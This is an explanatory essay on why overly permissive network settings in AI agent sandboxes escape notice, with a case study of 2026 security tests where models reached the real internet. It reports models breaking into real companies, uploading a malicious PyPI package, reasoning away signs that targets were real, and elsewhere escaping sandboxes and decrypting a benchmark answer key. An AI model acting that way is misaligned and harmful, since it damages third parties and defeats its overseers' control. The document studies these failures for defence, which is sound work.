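# Why permissive misconfigurations in agent sandboxes go undetected

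## Network limits on AI agents and why excess access raises no error

An AI agent is an AI model that works through many steps on its own, running commands and using tools until it finishes a task or gives up. Companies that build or test agents usually run them in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that should limit what the agent can reach, including which other computers it can contact. People write the rules for those limits and make mistakes. A restrictive misconfiguration is a setting that grants less access than intended, and a permissive misconfiguration is one that grants more. One wrong line in a settings file can cause either, but people tend to find restrictive misconfigurations quickly and can overlook permissive ones for months.

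Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug in a web application. To run the application's tests, the agent has to download packages from a public package server. The administrator who set up the sandbox meant to allow access only to that server, but mistyped its name. The download fails, so the agent can't run the tests and reports that it could not finish. The programmer still needs the bug fixed, so they look for the cause, and somebody corrects the typo, perhaps the same day.

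Now suppose the administrator typed nothing wrong but left the sandbox open to the whole internet. The download works, the tests run, the agent returns a fix, and the programmer accepts it. Everything anyone looks at is the same as it would have been under the right setting, so nobody has a reason to check the setting.

Both situations have occurred in public, and the open sandbox took much longer to discover. In the OpenAI forum thread *Codex cloud agent unable to install pnpm dependencies*, a user reported that their coding agent could not download packages. The agent had explained that connection errors stopped the installation and that it therefore couldn't run the tests, and the log gave the exact address that failed. Other users reported the same problem and shared workarounds until a reply announced that OpenAI had just made network access configurable. OpenAI had closed the network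 on purpose, but to the user this looks the same as a misconfiguration. The open sandbox was used in some security tests of the Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), machines in those tests had live internet access that neither Anthropic nor its testing partner knew about until July 2026, and Anthropic has since found an incident from as early as January.

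### What an agent needs from the network

An agent works in a loop. The model proposes a command, a program runs it inside the sandbox and returns the output, and the model reads the output and proposes the next command. OpenAI describes two layers of control over this loop in Codex, its coding agent. The sandbox determines what the agent can technically do, such as whether it can reach the network, and an approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask a person.

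Asking a person to approve an agent's actions is a weak control. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved roughly 93% of permission requests and paid less attention to each one as they received more. Anthropic then added a sandbox where the agent mostly runs without interruption, and requests fell by 84%. Users can stop reviewing each step because the sandbox restricts the agent. If the sandbox is looser than they believe, they have given up that review without getting the restriction they expected.

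A test run is one attempt by an agent at a set task, in an environment built for that task, and it usually ends with a score. Developers do very many test runs before they release a model. The agent's reasoning, commands and results in each run are stored in a transcript. Some operators also use a monitor, a program or model that reads an agent's activity and flags or blocks anything that isn't allowed.

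A sandbox with no network connection would be the easiest to check, but few agents can do useful work in one. The model usually runs on its developer's servers, so some part of the system has to reach the model's interface over the network. For example, Anthropic had to allow traffic from Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, to Anthropic's interface.

Agents doing programming tasks also need to reach package servers. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, the cloud version of Codex runs a setup script with full internet access, then starts the agent with access off by default. Users who turn access on can start from an empty list of permitted sites, use a ready-made list called "Common dependencies", or allow every site. The ready-made list has about 70 entries, including very large sites such as google.com, github.com and microsoft.com. GitHub also ships its Copilot agent with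 a firewall and a recommended list of permitted sites, which covers package servers for about a dozen programming languages.

Security tests also need a network because the network is part of the exercise. In a capture-the-flag test, the agent must break into a fictional target, typically another machine on the same network, and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

The right setting for most sandboxes is somewhere between no network access and full access, and it differs from task to task. An administrator therefore can't conclude that a sandbox is misconfigured just because it has some network access.

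### Terms for network limits

Egress filtering controls the connections that leave a machine or network. In practice, a program between the sandbox and the internet checks each connection's destination against a set of rules. In Claude Code, that program is a proxy running outside the sandbox, and commands inside have no other route to the network, according to Anthropic's documentation.

The rules usually take the form of an allowlist, which lists the permitted destinations. The filter refuses every other connection, a principle called default deny. The alternative is to list forbidden destinations and allow everything else.

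A control that breaks or is absent is fail-open if access is then granted and fail-closed if access is refused. Claude Code can behave either way. If the sandbox can't start because the machine lacks a required program, Claude Code by default runs the agent's commands without a sandbox. One setting makes it exit at startup instead, and Anthropic suggests that setting for organisations that treat the sandbox as a security requirement. The missing program then stops work and somebody installs it, whereas under the default work continues without it.

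A connection test is a deliberate attempt, from inside the sandbox, to make a connection that should be refused, so an error message means the test passed. In its documentation, Anthropic tells users to confirm that the sandbox works by having the agent run the test commands, because a command that the user types into Claude Code usually runs outside the sandbox and so doesn't test it.

A tripwire is any rule that raises an alarm when something crosses a defined boundary. A canary is a tripwire that uses a planted credential, file or address with no legitimate use, so any use of it raises an alarm. In an example from Anthropic, staff were discussing a malicious prompt in the company's internal chat when someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read that chat. They added a canary string to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

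### The 1975 argument for fail-safe defaults

Computer scientists described the difference between the two kinds of mistake long before anyone built an AI agent. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) discusses how to keep users of a shared computer out of each other's files, and offers eight design principles. One, called fail-safe defaults and credited to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser, begins, "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion."

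Saltzer and Schroeder argued for denying access by default because of what happens when a designer makes a mistake. If a mechanism grants access only on explicit permission, a forgotten entry or faulty check will probably stop someone from opening a file they have a right to, which is "a safe situation, since it will be quickly detected". If a mechanism grants access unless a rule excludes it, a forgotten exclusion lets someone open a file they have no right to, "a failure which may go unnoticed in normal use". They add that the designers of any large system will think too little about some of its objects, so the default that governs those objects should be to refuse access.

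Under their principle of simple design, Saltzer and Schroeder explained that faults that allow excess access go unnoticed because ordinary use does not usually include attempts to get in by an improper route. They concluded that someone has to inspect the protection software line by line, and that designers should keep it small enough for that to be feasible.

Alice tests her permission to read a file every time she opens it, but the rule that keeps everyone else out is tested only when someone else tries to read the file. Anyone who succeeds may not want to report it.

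*A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates fail-safe defaults with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders can't use to get in and insiders may use only in an emergency. The same door also illustrates why excess access goes undetected. If it jams shut, people will discover the fault at the next fire drill. But they may not notice if the lock fails and the door opens from the street, because customers still use the front entrance and the exit looks the same.

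Massacci argues in *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security* that default deny may no longer be sufficient for connected devices, cars and planes. Refusing a command to a moving vehicle is not obviously safe. This objection concerns whether refusals are safe and doesn't dispute that they are noticeable. In an agent sandbox, a wrongful refusal usually results in a failed task, so default deny is easier to defend there than in a plane.

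The argument has a more serious limit, because Saltzer and Schroeder say only that mistakes in a permission-based mechanism *tend* to end in refusal. Some mistakes still allow too much access, such as an extra entry in an allowlist or a correct allowlist that the software never applies. Default deny turns many mistakes into refusals, which people will notice, but it doesn't make the remaining mistakes easier to see.

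### Alarms for refusals only

Current agent software reports blocked requests promptly. When GitHub Copilot's firewall blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to the pull request (the page where programmers review a proposed change) with the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. Claude Code includes the blocked host in the command's result. An earlier edition of its documentation, Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, states that users are notified immediately whenever the agent tries to go outside the limits.

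A connection that goes through when it should have been blocked raises no error, and it is hard to see how the filter alone could raise one. The filter only applies the rules in force. To flag a permitted connection as a mistake, it would need a separate statement of what the administrator wanted, and usually there isn't one.

The advice to users is lopsided in the same way. On testing, *Sandboxing* recommended only that users "Verify your sandbox settings don't block legitimate workflows", which checks for restrictive mistakes. The newer edition is better because it includes the procedure for confirming that commands run inside the sandbox. But its long troubleshooting section covers commands that fail or hang and settings that won't save, and has no entry for a command that succeeds when it should have failed. This omission is understandable, since people consult a troubleshooting page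 when they notice a problem.

A user on OpenAI's forum selected unrestricted internet access for Codex but found that requests to anything beyond the common package servers were still refused. The user tested this extensively, worked out roughly what the hidden rule was, and asked OpenAI to fix the problem in a post titled *Codex with ‘unrestricted internet access’ are still hard-blocked by an internal allowlist*. If the setting had instead shown access as off while it was actually open, there would have been no failed request to prompt the user to investigate.

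### How repairing a refusal creates excess access

Network limits that are too strict can lead to ones that are too permissive, because people usually respond to a refused connection by loosening a restriction.

Shen, Shan and Zhou, in *Multiview* (2023), studied how system administrators deal with wrongly refused access. They observe that users report refused requests to administrators but rarely notice or complain about having too much permission. They also cite an earlier study of real cases in which 38.1% of the repairs introduced a security misconfiguration. In one discussion of a web server that was refusing a legitimate request, the top-voted answer was to turn off the server's access control.

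A case adapted from real life shows how excess access can go unnoticed without anyone being foolish. A volunteer needs to read one year's applications, which are in a folder that only staff can open. The administrator could add a rule for that folder alone, but it takes less work to open every year's applications to the volunteer or add the volunteer to the staff group. All three fixes remove the error, so the volunteer can't tell which one the administrator chose.

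*How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (2017) attributes many of the bad repairs to trial and error, caused by the poor information in most refusal messages. An administrator who doesn't know which rule caused the refusal tries one change after another and stops when the request succeeds. This process loosens settings that are too tight but has no step for correcting those that are too loose. Better information seems to help a good deal. Shen and colleagues built a tool that lists the possible repairs and shows how each would affect everyone's access. They gave five real problems to 20 people, 11 of them professionals, and the share of insecure repairs fell from 44.0% without the tool to 2.0% with it, though the study was small and run by the tool's own designers.

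These findings come from studies of web servers, databases and file systems, not agents, but the conditions in agent sandboxes seem similar. OpenAI warns its users that finding the right domains to permit "might take some trial and error", and the same menu has an option to permit all domains. If three installations fail, each because a different domain was missing from the list, a programmer may see that option as the obvious way to stop the failures.

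### What an agent changes

Saltzer and Schroeder's explanation relied on ordinary users not probing for extra access, but agents do probe for it. Anthropic writes that its more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected paths to a goal, often around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. The company has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task, search a project's history for the answers to a coding test, and identify the benchmark they were taking so they could decrypt its answer key.

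An agent that tries every network route should find an open one sooner than a person would, but its operators can easily miss the misconfiguration. A blocked connection produces an error in the output, whereas one that should have been blocked but wasn't shows up only as progress on the task. The agent finishes more often or scores higher, which is what operators measure, and few people investigate a good result as thoroughly as a bad one. The agent also has no reason to mention that a connection worked unless its instructions ask for it.

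An open network path can also hide other faults. In some of the runs that Anthropic described in July 2026, the agent turned to the internet after failing to reach the simulated target it was supposed to attack. In a properly closed sandbox, those runs would probably have failed, and someone might have asked why the target was unreachable. Because the agent could try the internet instead, the unreachable target drew less attention.

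An agent's transcript may still record every connection it made, in more detail than most human users leave behind. But the transcript doesn't alert anyone, so someone has to decide to read it, usually because something failed.

In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, a commentary for the security company Sophos, McKerchar draws a practical rule from the same events, that an agent should be assumed to have access to the whole internet until someone proves it is contained. This reverses the usual practice of treating a sandbox as closed until something goes wrong. The rule is sensible, but ordinary operation will never prove that an agent is contained.

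### Misconfiguration and escape

An agent can reach somewhere it shouldn't through either a misconfiguration or an escape. In a misconfiguration, someone left the path open and the agent used it by making an ordinary connection. An escape involves the agent exploiting a flaw in the software that confines it.

The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents both happened in 2026, within a few months of each other. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. Nine days later, Anthropic reported its own incidents and stressed that the Claude models had got out through an open path, not by exploiting a flaw. McKerchar draws the same contrast.

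A connection test will catch an open network path, because the test and the agent make the same ordinary connection and get the same result. The test will usually miss an exploitable flaw, because the filter does refuse ordinary connections and the agent escapes by doing something unusual. Dealing with escapes requires better software and monitors that recognise strange behaviour. Those monitors may miss a misconfiguration, because the agent may do nothing strange before it reaches a real system.

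The difference also matters for assigning blame, though less clearly. Anthropic judged that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the model's disposition to act as its developers intend, but acknowledged that the distinction is not perfectly sharp. Even when a connection is open, an agent that uses it may have had good reason to suspect that it shouldn't.

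Some cases don't fit cleanly into either category. An allowlist can contain only the domains its author chose and still grant more than the author intended, because permission to contact a site is permission to use everything the site offers. For this reason, Anthropic now suggests thinking of an allowlist entry as a grant of capability. A bug in the sandbox software can also open the network by itself, as when one sandbox treated an empty allowlist as no restriction. The agent doesn't have to exploit such a bug or even know about it. Ordinary connections go through without an error, so for detection purposes the bug belongs with the misconfigurations.

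## Security tests at Irregular that were connected to the internet by mistake

The open sandbox behind Anthropic's July 2026 disclosure belonged to Irregular, a company that AI developers hire to test new models for security risks before release. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that models from OpenAI, Meta and Google also broke into real systems during Irregular's tests, and that Irregular regards all these breaches as one issue.

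Anthropic's prompt for each test stated that the model had no internet access. OpenAI's models were told the same, and OpenAI (2026) describes the tests as "intended to be isolated from the internet". But a model could reach the whole public internet from inside the test.

Irregular's account of the fault is less clear. In its mid-August postmortem, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular says that internet access was available unintentionally. It also argues that some tests need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, was more specific in November. He told Bloomberg that the isolation controls were not configured for these tests and that Irregular corrected the problem the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). If so, the fault was a missing control in a fail-open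 environment, which let every connection through.

### From the first known run to the disclosure

The earliest known run dates from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Three more incidents followed between April and July. Public records give the exact day of one, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public registry of Python software. Hakan (2026) traced the package in *Edition 14* of the newsletter *readwrite* and found that it went online on 18 July.

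Anthropic began to review its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. It found signs of internet access that day and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. By the next day it had identified three incidents among 141,006 runs. On 27 July it notified Irregular and the three organisations whose systems the models had entered. Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July, and Anthropic published its account on 30 July. OpenAI went public on 4 August, Meta on 5 August, and Google last, about seven weeks after Anthropic.

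Anthropic's July review missed the January run. The company found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, covers all four incidents and mentions a later search of about 481 million transcripts that found nothing else as severe.

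The misconfiguration therefore went unnoticed for about six months, if the January run and the later ones had the same cause. It may be older, because neither company's account gives the date when Irregular first ran these tests without isolation.

Nothing in the tests themselves prompted Anthropic to look. It was searching for escapes like OpenAI's and found an open connection instead.

### Seven runs and the traces they left

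All the runs were capture-the-flag tests, and each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. The prompts described a fictional target but didn't state which systems were in scope.

Four of the seven runs used Claude Opus 4.7, all in the same test. The model's task was to break into a fictional company's chat application and find the name of a user. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model took about 1,800 actions against the intended target without success. It then searched for anything else that belonged to the company and found a real business with a nearly identical name. It downloaded user records from that business, changed some of them and deleted an account. In all four runs, the model wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it did not stop for that reason in any of them. In two, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

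Claude Mythos 5 found a document in its simulated network with instructions for employees to install a Python package that didn't exist. The model created a malicious package with that name and uploaded it to PyPI, where 15 outside systems installed it. One of those systems leaked credentials, which the model used to get into a security company's database. Early in the run, the model wrote that the registry's protection against automated sign-ups "smells like the REAL internet". One action later, it wrote that the internet was probably simulated, and it never seriously reconsidered.

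An internal research model lost its target partway through the task because the test environment automatically shut down the target machine after 24 hours. The model then ran experiments to find out whether the internet was real and concluded that it was a sealed replica. It then broke into an unrelated company's system. Later it recognised the company's name, declared the system out of scope and stopped.

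The early version of Opus 4.6 made its own target unreachable by giving it a network address that another machine already had. It recognised that it could no longer complete the task and tried to quit, but the quit command failed because of a mistake in Anthropic's test software. It tried to quit seven more times, and between attempts it got into a third party's machine, found a password there and gained administrator access. In its reasoning, it almost always treated the machines as part of the exercise. It raised the possibility that they belonged to somebody else in about 1% of that reasoning.

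These runs left plenty of evidence. The transcripts recorded what the models did and, in five of the seven runs, included a plain statement that the target was real. The database of the company that Opus 4.7 attacked contained user accounts with names such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI instances had created. An administrator who read the user list might have wondered about these names, since "CTF" is the usual abbreviation for capture-the-flag.

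The package left public traces too. PyPI quarantined it within 18 minutes of publication, according to Hakan, and anyone can see its download statistics and change log. But PyPI's defenders didn't need to know who had made the package, because removing it dealt with the threat. OSV's *MAL-2026-10779* (2026), an entry in a public database of malicious software, now attributes the package to an Anthropic agent in a misconfigured test environment. Hakan confirmed the link from the public data, but points out that this only works for someone who already has some idea what to look for.

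### Why the tests showed no fault

Irregular typically runs thousands of simulations before a model's release. In the vast majority, the models stayed inside the simulated network, so those runs would have looked the same without the internet connection.

The errors in the runs that went wrong didn't lead anyone to the fault either. A capture-the-flag test measures whether a model can do something difficult, so a run that ends without the flag is a valid result. In January, a target went offline, a quit command failed, and a model tried to give up eight times, but the run continued until it had used up its text budget. In ordinary work, somebody would probably have looked into at least one of these problems.

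The open connection was also useful to the models because they were stuck inside the simulation. The research model and Opus 4.6 had no target left to attack. Anthropic wrote in July that Opus 4.7 had difficulty reaching its simulated target, but in September it wrote that the model attacked the target for most of the session and couldn't find the flag. In both accounts, the model had stopped making progress inside the simulation before it went onto the internet.

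Anthropic later replayed the research model's run with a working command for ending the task when the environment was broken. In every replay, the model used the command within four turns of discovering that its target was down. It seems that this command, a much simpler fix than better network security, would have prevented at least that break-in.

### A prompt in place of a network rule

The network was Irregular's, but the only statement that the internet was off was in Anthropic's prompt, which had no effect on the connection. The prompt did affect how the models interpreted what they found, because a model that has been told it has no internet access can explain any website it reaches as fake. Mythos 5 even treated the 2026 date on its machines as evidence that someone had staged the environment.

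A later Anthropic experiment gives some reason to doubt the company's suggestion in July that Claude probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope. Researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run from points near its harmful actions and inserted a reminder to leave all other systems alone. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it read, but 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. An instruction at the top of the prompt would have been more than a thousand actions old by the time the model published its package. The experiment didn't test an instruction given at the start, which might have kept the model from ever moving toward those actions.

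Nobody compared the prompt with the network, which Anthropic blames on a "misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner". Neither company has explained who was supposed to close the network or check it. Irregular now plans a clearer process for agreeing with customers on each test's setup and assumptions, which suggests that the old process was unclear. Each company probably relied on the other. Anthropic could assume that the environment matched the prompt, and Irregular sometimes allows internet access on purpose, so it had less reason to find a working connection odd.

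A check would also have had to cover more than the agent's own machine. In the Opus 4.7 runs, that machine had direct internet access. Mythos 5 got out with credentials it found during the task. The research model went through the machines it was supposed to attack, which also had internet access, and Opus 4.6 found the same route. In some of these cases, a connection test from the agent's machine alone might have failed, and the tester would have concluded that the sandbox was closed.

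### Attacks that looked like part of the test

In Irregular's tests, the models were supposed to do things that would stand out in most networks, such as guessing passwords and copying a database. Irregular says that existing monitoring tools flag most of the models' legitimate actions, and that there are too many logs for people to read in full. Similarly, Anthropic doesn't use its product safeguards against hacking in such tests, because they would flag too much.

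For one scenario, Irregular chose a company name that it believed was fictional but that matched a real domain. This made the real attacks even harder to tell from simulated ones, because anyone who skimmed the transcript would have seen a model attack the company it was told to attack.

Permitted and forbidden attacks are hard to tell apart by their methods, but much easier by the addresses they target. This weakens Irregular's explanation for tests that are supposed to have no internet access, because a single logged connection to a public address is enough to show that something is wrong. The explanation is stronger for tests where Irregular deliberately allows some internet access, because their logs would also contain legitimate outside traffic. Anthropic concedes that several ordinary precautions would have helped, including checking every route to the internet beforehand, monitoring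 the logs in real time and reviewing the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

Irregular also had little time. Customers usually expect results in about 48 to 72 hours, and the longest of the seven runs took 34 hours. The published transcript of the Mythos 5 run is 1,022 pages long, by Hakan's count. A person could not read many transcripts that long before the deadline.

The victims could still have revealed the mistake by complaining. By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations it then knew about, and neither had detected the intrusion. Irregular says the domain with the matching name lacked several common security practices, which made it easy to break into and may also explain why nobody there noticed.

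### What the other developers reported

The incident OpenAI described closely resembles the Opus 4.7 incident. The name of a fictional target matched a real domain, and the model exploited a basic weakness in the real website, mistaking it for part of the simulation. The model also found credentials and used them to operate the site. OpenAI stressed that the model hadn't broken out of a sandbox. When OpenAI published its account, Irregular had found no effect beyond the site's own data, but was still investigating.

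Meta published less. A spokesperson said that "a misconfiguration by Irregular" had given one of its models internet access, according to a news report quoted in Willison's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). The model then exploited a vulnerability at another company. Meta did not name the model, but the news site The Information identified it as Muse Spark 1.1, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026). In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned whether Meta's own containment and real-time detection were adequate, although the faulty environment was Irregular's. The question is fair, since a developer that hands over a model with its safeguards off still has an interest in knowing where the model can connect.

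The companies also differ over whose mistake it was. Meta named Irregular outright. In July, Anthropic attributed the mistake to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and said it would approach the fixes as if the responsibility were its own. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described it as a misconfiguration inside a third party's environment. These descriptions can all be true, but the July account is more useful for preventing a repeat because it covers both the missing check between the companies and the missing control.

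### Irregular's postmortem and its critics

Irregular wrote that the issue "originated from a single evaluation scenario" and that the public disclosures were not materially separate incidents. Anthropic contradicts the first claim, writing that each of its three July incidents involved a different fictional scenario, and the January run took place in yet another challenge. Irregular's description fits the incident with the matching name, which affected several of its customers and takes up most of its postmortem, but not the malicious package or the two runs that lost their targets.

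In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, similarly objected that incidents with a shared root cause are still separate incidents, and that Irregular took advantage of the ambiguity. Although the shared root cause needed only one repair, Anthropic's seven runs gave the two companies at least seven chances to detect it.

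Irregular also wrote that the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. Anthropic's July figure of 6 runs out of 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500, is compatible with this, though Anthropic's total wasn't limited to Irregular's tests. Both figures count the runs in which a model attacked a real system. Neither company has published the number of runs in which the internet was open, which could be far higher and is needed to judge the misconfiguration.

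According to Irregular, the incidents were also hard to detect because they usually came late, often after hundreds of turns. That is true of Opus 4.7, which found the real company after about 1,800 of its 2,074 actions. But Mythos 5 reached the real internet at around action 30 of 1,881 and decided on its plan before action 70. It didn't publish the package until about action 1,400, mostly because it had trouble getting an email account. An alarm on the first outside connection would have gone off well over a thousand actions before that, leaving time to stop the run.

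Woodward found three different explanations in the postmortem for the matching name. Irregular attributed it to human oversight, then added that the domain was not widely known, and later warned that someone can register a domain after a test has been designed. Woodward pointed out that Irregular's proposed remedy, checking the names again before each run, would directly address only the last of these. Irregular should probably check the names anyway, but the match would have done no harm if the network had been closed.

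Other critics were blunter. Zack Korman, who runs the security company Embroidery, called the postmortem "full of excuses". Justin Elze of the consultancy TrustedSec thought Irregular should have solved the problem of monitoring before it sold testing services. The Record also saw a possible contradiction in Irregular's plan to expand manual review after calling it insufficient. This seems a bit unfair, because Irregular had written that manual review was still necessary. The Record also remarked that Irregular didn't say whether it had notified the affected third parties. This seems to conflict with the postmortem, where Irregular wrote that it had ensured they were notified.

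Woodward's complaint that an outside reader can't check anything in the postmortem is harder to answer. Irregular gave no dates, no total number of incidents and no criteria for judging whether its new safeguards work. Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that Irregular had declined, a week before the postmortem, to say whether customers other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were affected. Irregular wrote in the postmortem that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google did not disclose its incident until September.

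Experts disagree about whether the case calls for new methods. In Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy calls closing off the internet a matter of "basic control measures". Matt Fredrikson, whose company Gray Swan also tests AI models, suspects that the field needs new best practices. Mittelsteadt has the stronger argument for this fault. According to Semafor's source, Irregular cut off internet access entirely for the models it tests after the incidents, so the control was evidently available. Irregular thinks that better use of existing safeguards would prevent most incidents of this kind, though it doubts this will remain true as models improve.

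### Operational failure or misaligned models

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure because the models had received false information. They were told to attack and assured that nothing they could reach was real, and they believed that assurance, "arguably reasonably".

By September, Anthropic had changed its mind about the last step, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed. It now faulted the models for biased reasoning, which means selectively interpreting evidence in ways that justify what they are doing, and for recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

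The evidence for biased reasoning comes mainly from comparing the model's reasoning during its run with the judgments of fresh copies. Researchers showed a fresh copy of Mythos 5 each output the model had received during its run, without the surrounding context. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems, while the model's reasoning during the run had clearly labelled the evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. The gap was smaller for the research model, at 66% against 31%, during the period when it was actively investigating the question.

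This shows that the models could recognise the evidence. But the fresh copies had not read a prompt falsely stating that there was no internet access, which could explain part of the gap. The comparison can't separate the effect of that prompt from the effect of any tendency to prioritise finishing the task.

Other experiments are harder to explain away. Researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript just before the point where the model settled on the package plan, making the internet look more real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at about 45%. The model gave up its original route only when the output included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

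Opus 4.7 had already accepted that its target was real, so further evidence of this made almost no difference. In unedited replays, it engaged with the real site about 69% of the time. But a banner stating that access was not permitted reduced this to about 23%, most of it harmless browsing, and a direct note from the operator reduced it to zero. The model had apparently assumed that it had permission, and it almost never checked.

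Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski object to this way of describing the models. In *Anthropic's AI cyber incidents raise questions over how frontier models are trained*, they comment on one of Anthropic's statements about the incidents and call terms such as "motivated reasoning" the language of intent, which they consider potentially misleading. Their warning about wording is reasonable, but most of Anthropic's findings don't depend on these terms, because the replays measure what the models did under different conditions.

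Irregular takes a view closer to Anthropic's original one. It argues that the incident with the matching name reveals nothing notable about any particular model, because the site was so poorly protected that most leading models could have broken in. Models from several developers made the same mistake, which also suggests that the environment they shared was the cause. But when Anthropic simulated the situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs and Claude Sonnet 5 in 12%. The exact percentages mean little, because the software running the simulation actively pushed the models towards bad behaviour, and a model that called the environment fake was right. Still, a difference that large is hard to attribute to the network.

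On both the July and September readings, the misconfiguration was necessary for the incidents. Even in September, Anthropic believed that they would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. On the July reading, the misconfiguration was also close to sufficient, because any capable model given the same false information might have done the same. Closing the network and correcting the prompt would therefore fix most of the problem. On the September reading, the misconfiguration exposed a weakness that the models would carry into any other sandbox with an open path, even one with an accurate prompt. That makes permissive settings more dangerous everywhere, which is presumably one reason Anthropic has introduced new requirements for its testing partners as well as changing how it trains its models.

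The September reading also means that agents can't be relied on to report a misconfiguration. The agent is often the only party able to see that a connection works when it shouldn't, and a well-behaved agent might stop and report it, but a model that explains the evidence away will not. Better reasoning alone would not have been enough, though. Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was real, and the research model recognised its mistake and stopped, but in both cases the information stayed in the transcript until Anthropic went looking. As far as the published accounts show, the models had no channel for reporting a fault to a person, and in January the one command that might have allowed it was broken.

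### The outstanding investigations

Almost everything known about the case comes from the companies involved. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation. METR will have access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement, announced on 9 September, runs for eight weeks and can be extended.

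As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published its findings, though it has since published other work on Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on a report that Anthropic wrote. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns how much AI speeds up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for that assessment, so METR's access to the transcripts does not guarantee that the public will see what METR saw.

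Irregular's white paper on how to run such tests safely doesn't seem to have appeared either. Irregular promised it in August without giving a release date, and OpenAI said it would take part. Until one of these documents comes out, there is no public answer to how many tests ran with internet access, or when this began.

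## Anthropic's search of its stored transcripts

Anthropic had evidence of these break-ins in its stored transcripts but didn't look for it until July. In its August post, Anthropic said it had monitored some high-risk evaluations but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts after the runs were over.

In April, Anthropic had begun a company-wide effort that moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. But it writes that this work missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

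### What a random sample would have caught

Reviewing a sample of transcripts works well for finding common behaviour. If a model cheats in 5% of its runs, someone who reads 100 transcripts will almost certainly find an example. The break-ins were much rarer. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in July and found six harmful ones.

If reviewers pick a random fraction *f* of those runs, each harmful run has a probability of 1 − *f* of being left out, so the chance that the sample contains at least one of the six is 1 − (1 − *f*)⁶. That chance is about 5.9% for a 1% sample (about 1,400 transcripts) and about 47% for a 10% sample (about 14,100). A 95% chance would require about 55,400 transcripts, or 39% of the total.

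Anthropic's August post doesn't give the size of its samples, but these figures are optimistic for any size. They hold only if reviewers recognise every harmful run they read. If an automated review recognises only half of them, the chance of detecting at least one harmful run in a 10% sample drops from 47% to about 26%. The figures also count all six runs, which took place between April and July. To catch the problem early, a reviewer would have had to find the first run, which had a 10% chance of being in a 10% sample.

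Anthropic probably had the resources to review every run rather than a sample, because in July it identified all three incidents within a day of starting its review. That search was rough, but a rough search of every run would probably have been better at finding something this rare than a careful reading of a few.

### The transcripts that the July search missed

The July search covered 141,006 runs in which, as Anthropic put it, Claude "could have obtained internet access". SecurityWeek makes a stronger claim, describing the same transcripts as "believed to involve internet access". Anthropic included runs where access seemed possible, so the figure is not a count of runs where the internet was actually open.

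Because there were so many transcripts and Anthropic wanted to disclose any incidents quickly, it relied on what it calls an agentic search, in which an AI agent looks for the relevant material. This search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also turned out to have had internet access, including the January run.

Anthropic doesn't explain why the search missed this set. The mistake appears to have been about which transcripts to search, rather than a reviewer misjudging a harmful run. If so, reading the 141,006 runs more carefully would not have helped.

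Anthropic's search left out a relevant set of transcripts. Like an overly permissive sandbox, the omission was hard to notice because it caused no obvious problem. The search ran slightly faster, and its results looked complete. If Anthropic had instead included a million irrelevant transcripts, the search would have taken longer and somebody might have asked why. Anthropic noticed the omission only because it was gathering transcripts for METR.

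### The search of 481 million transcripts

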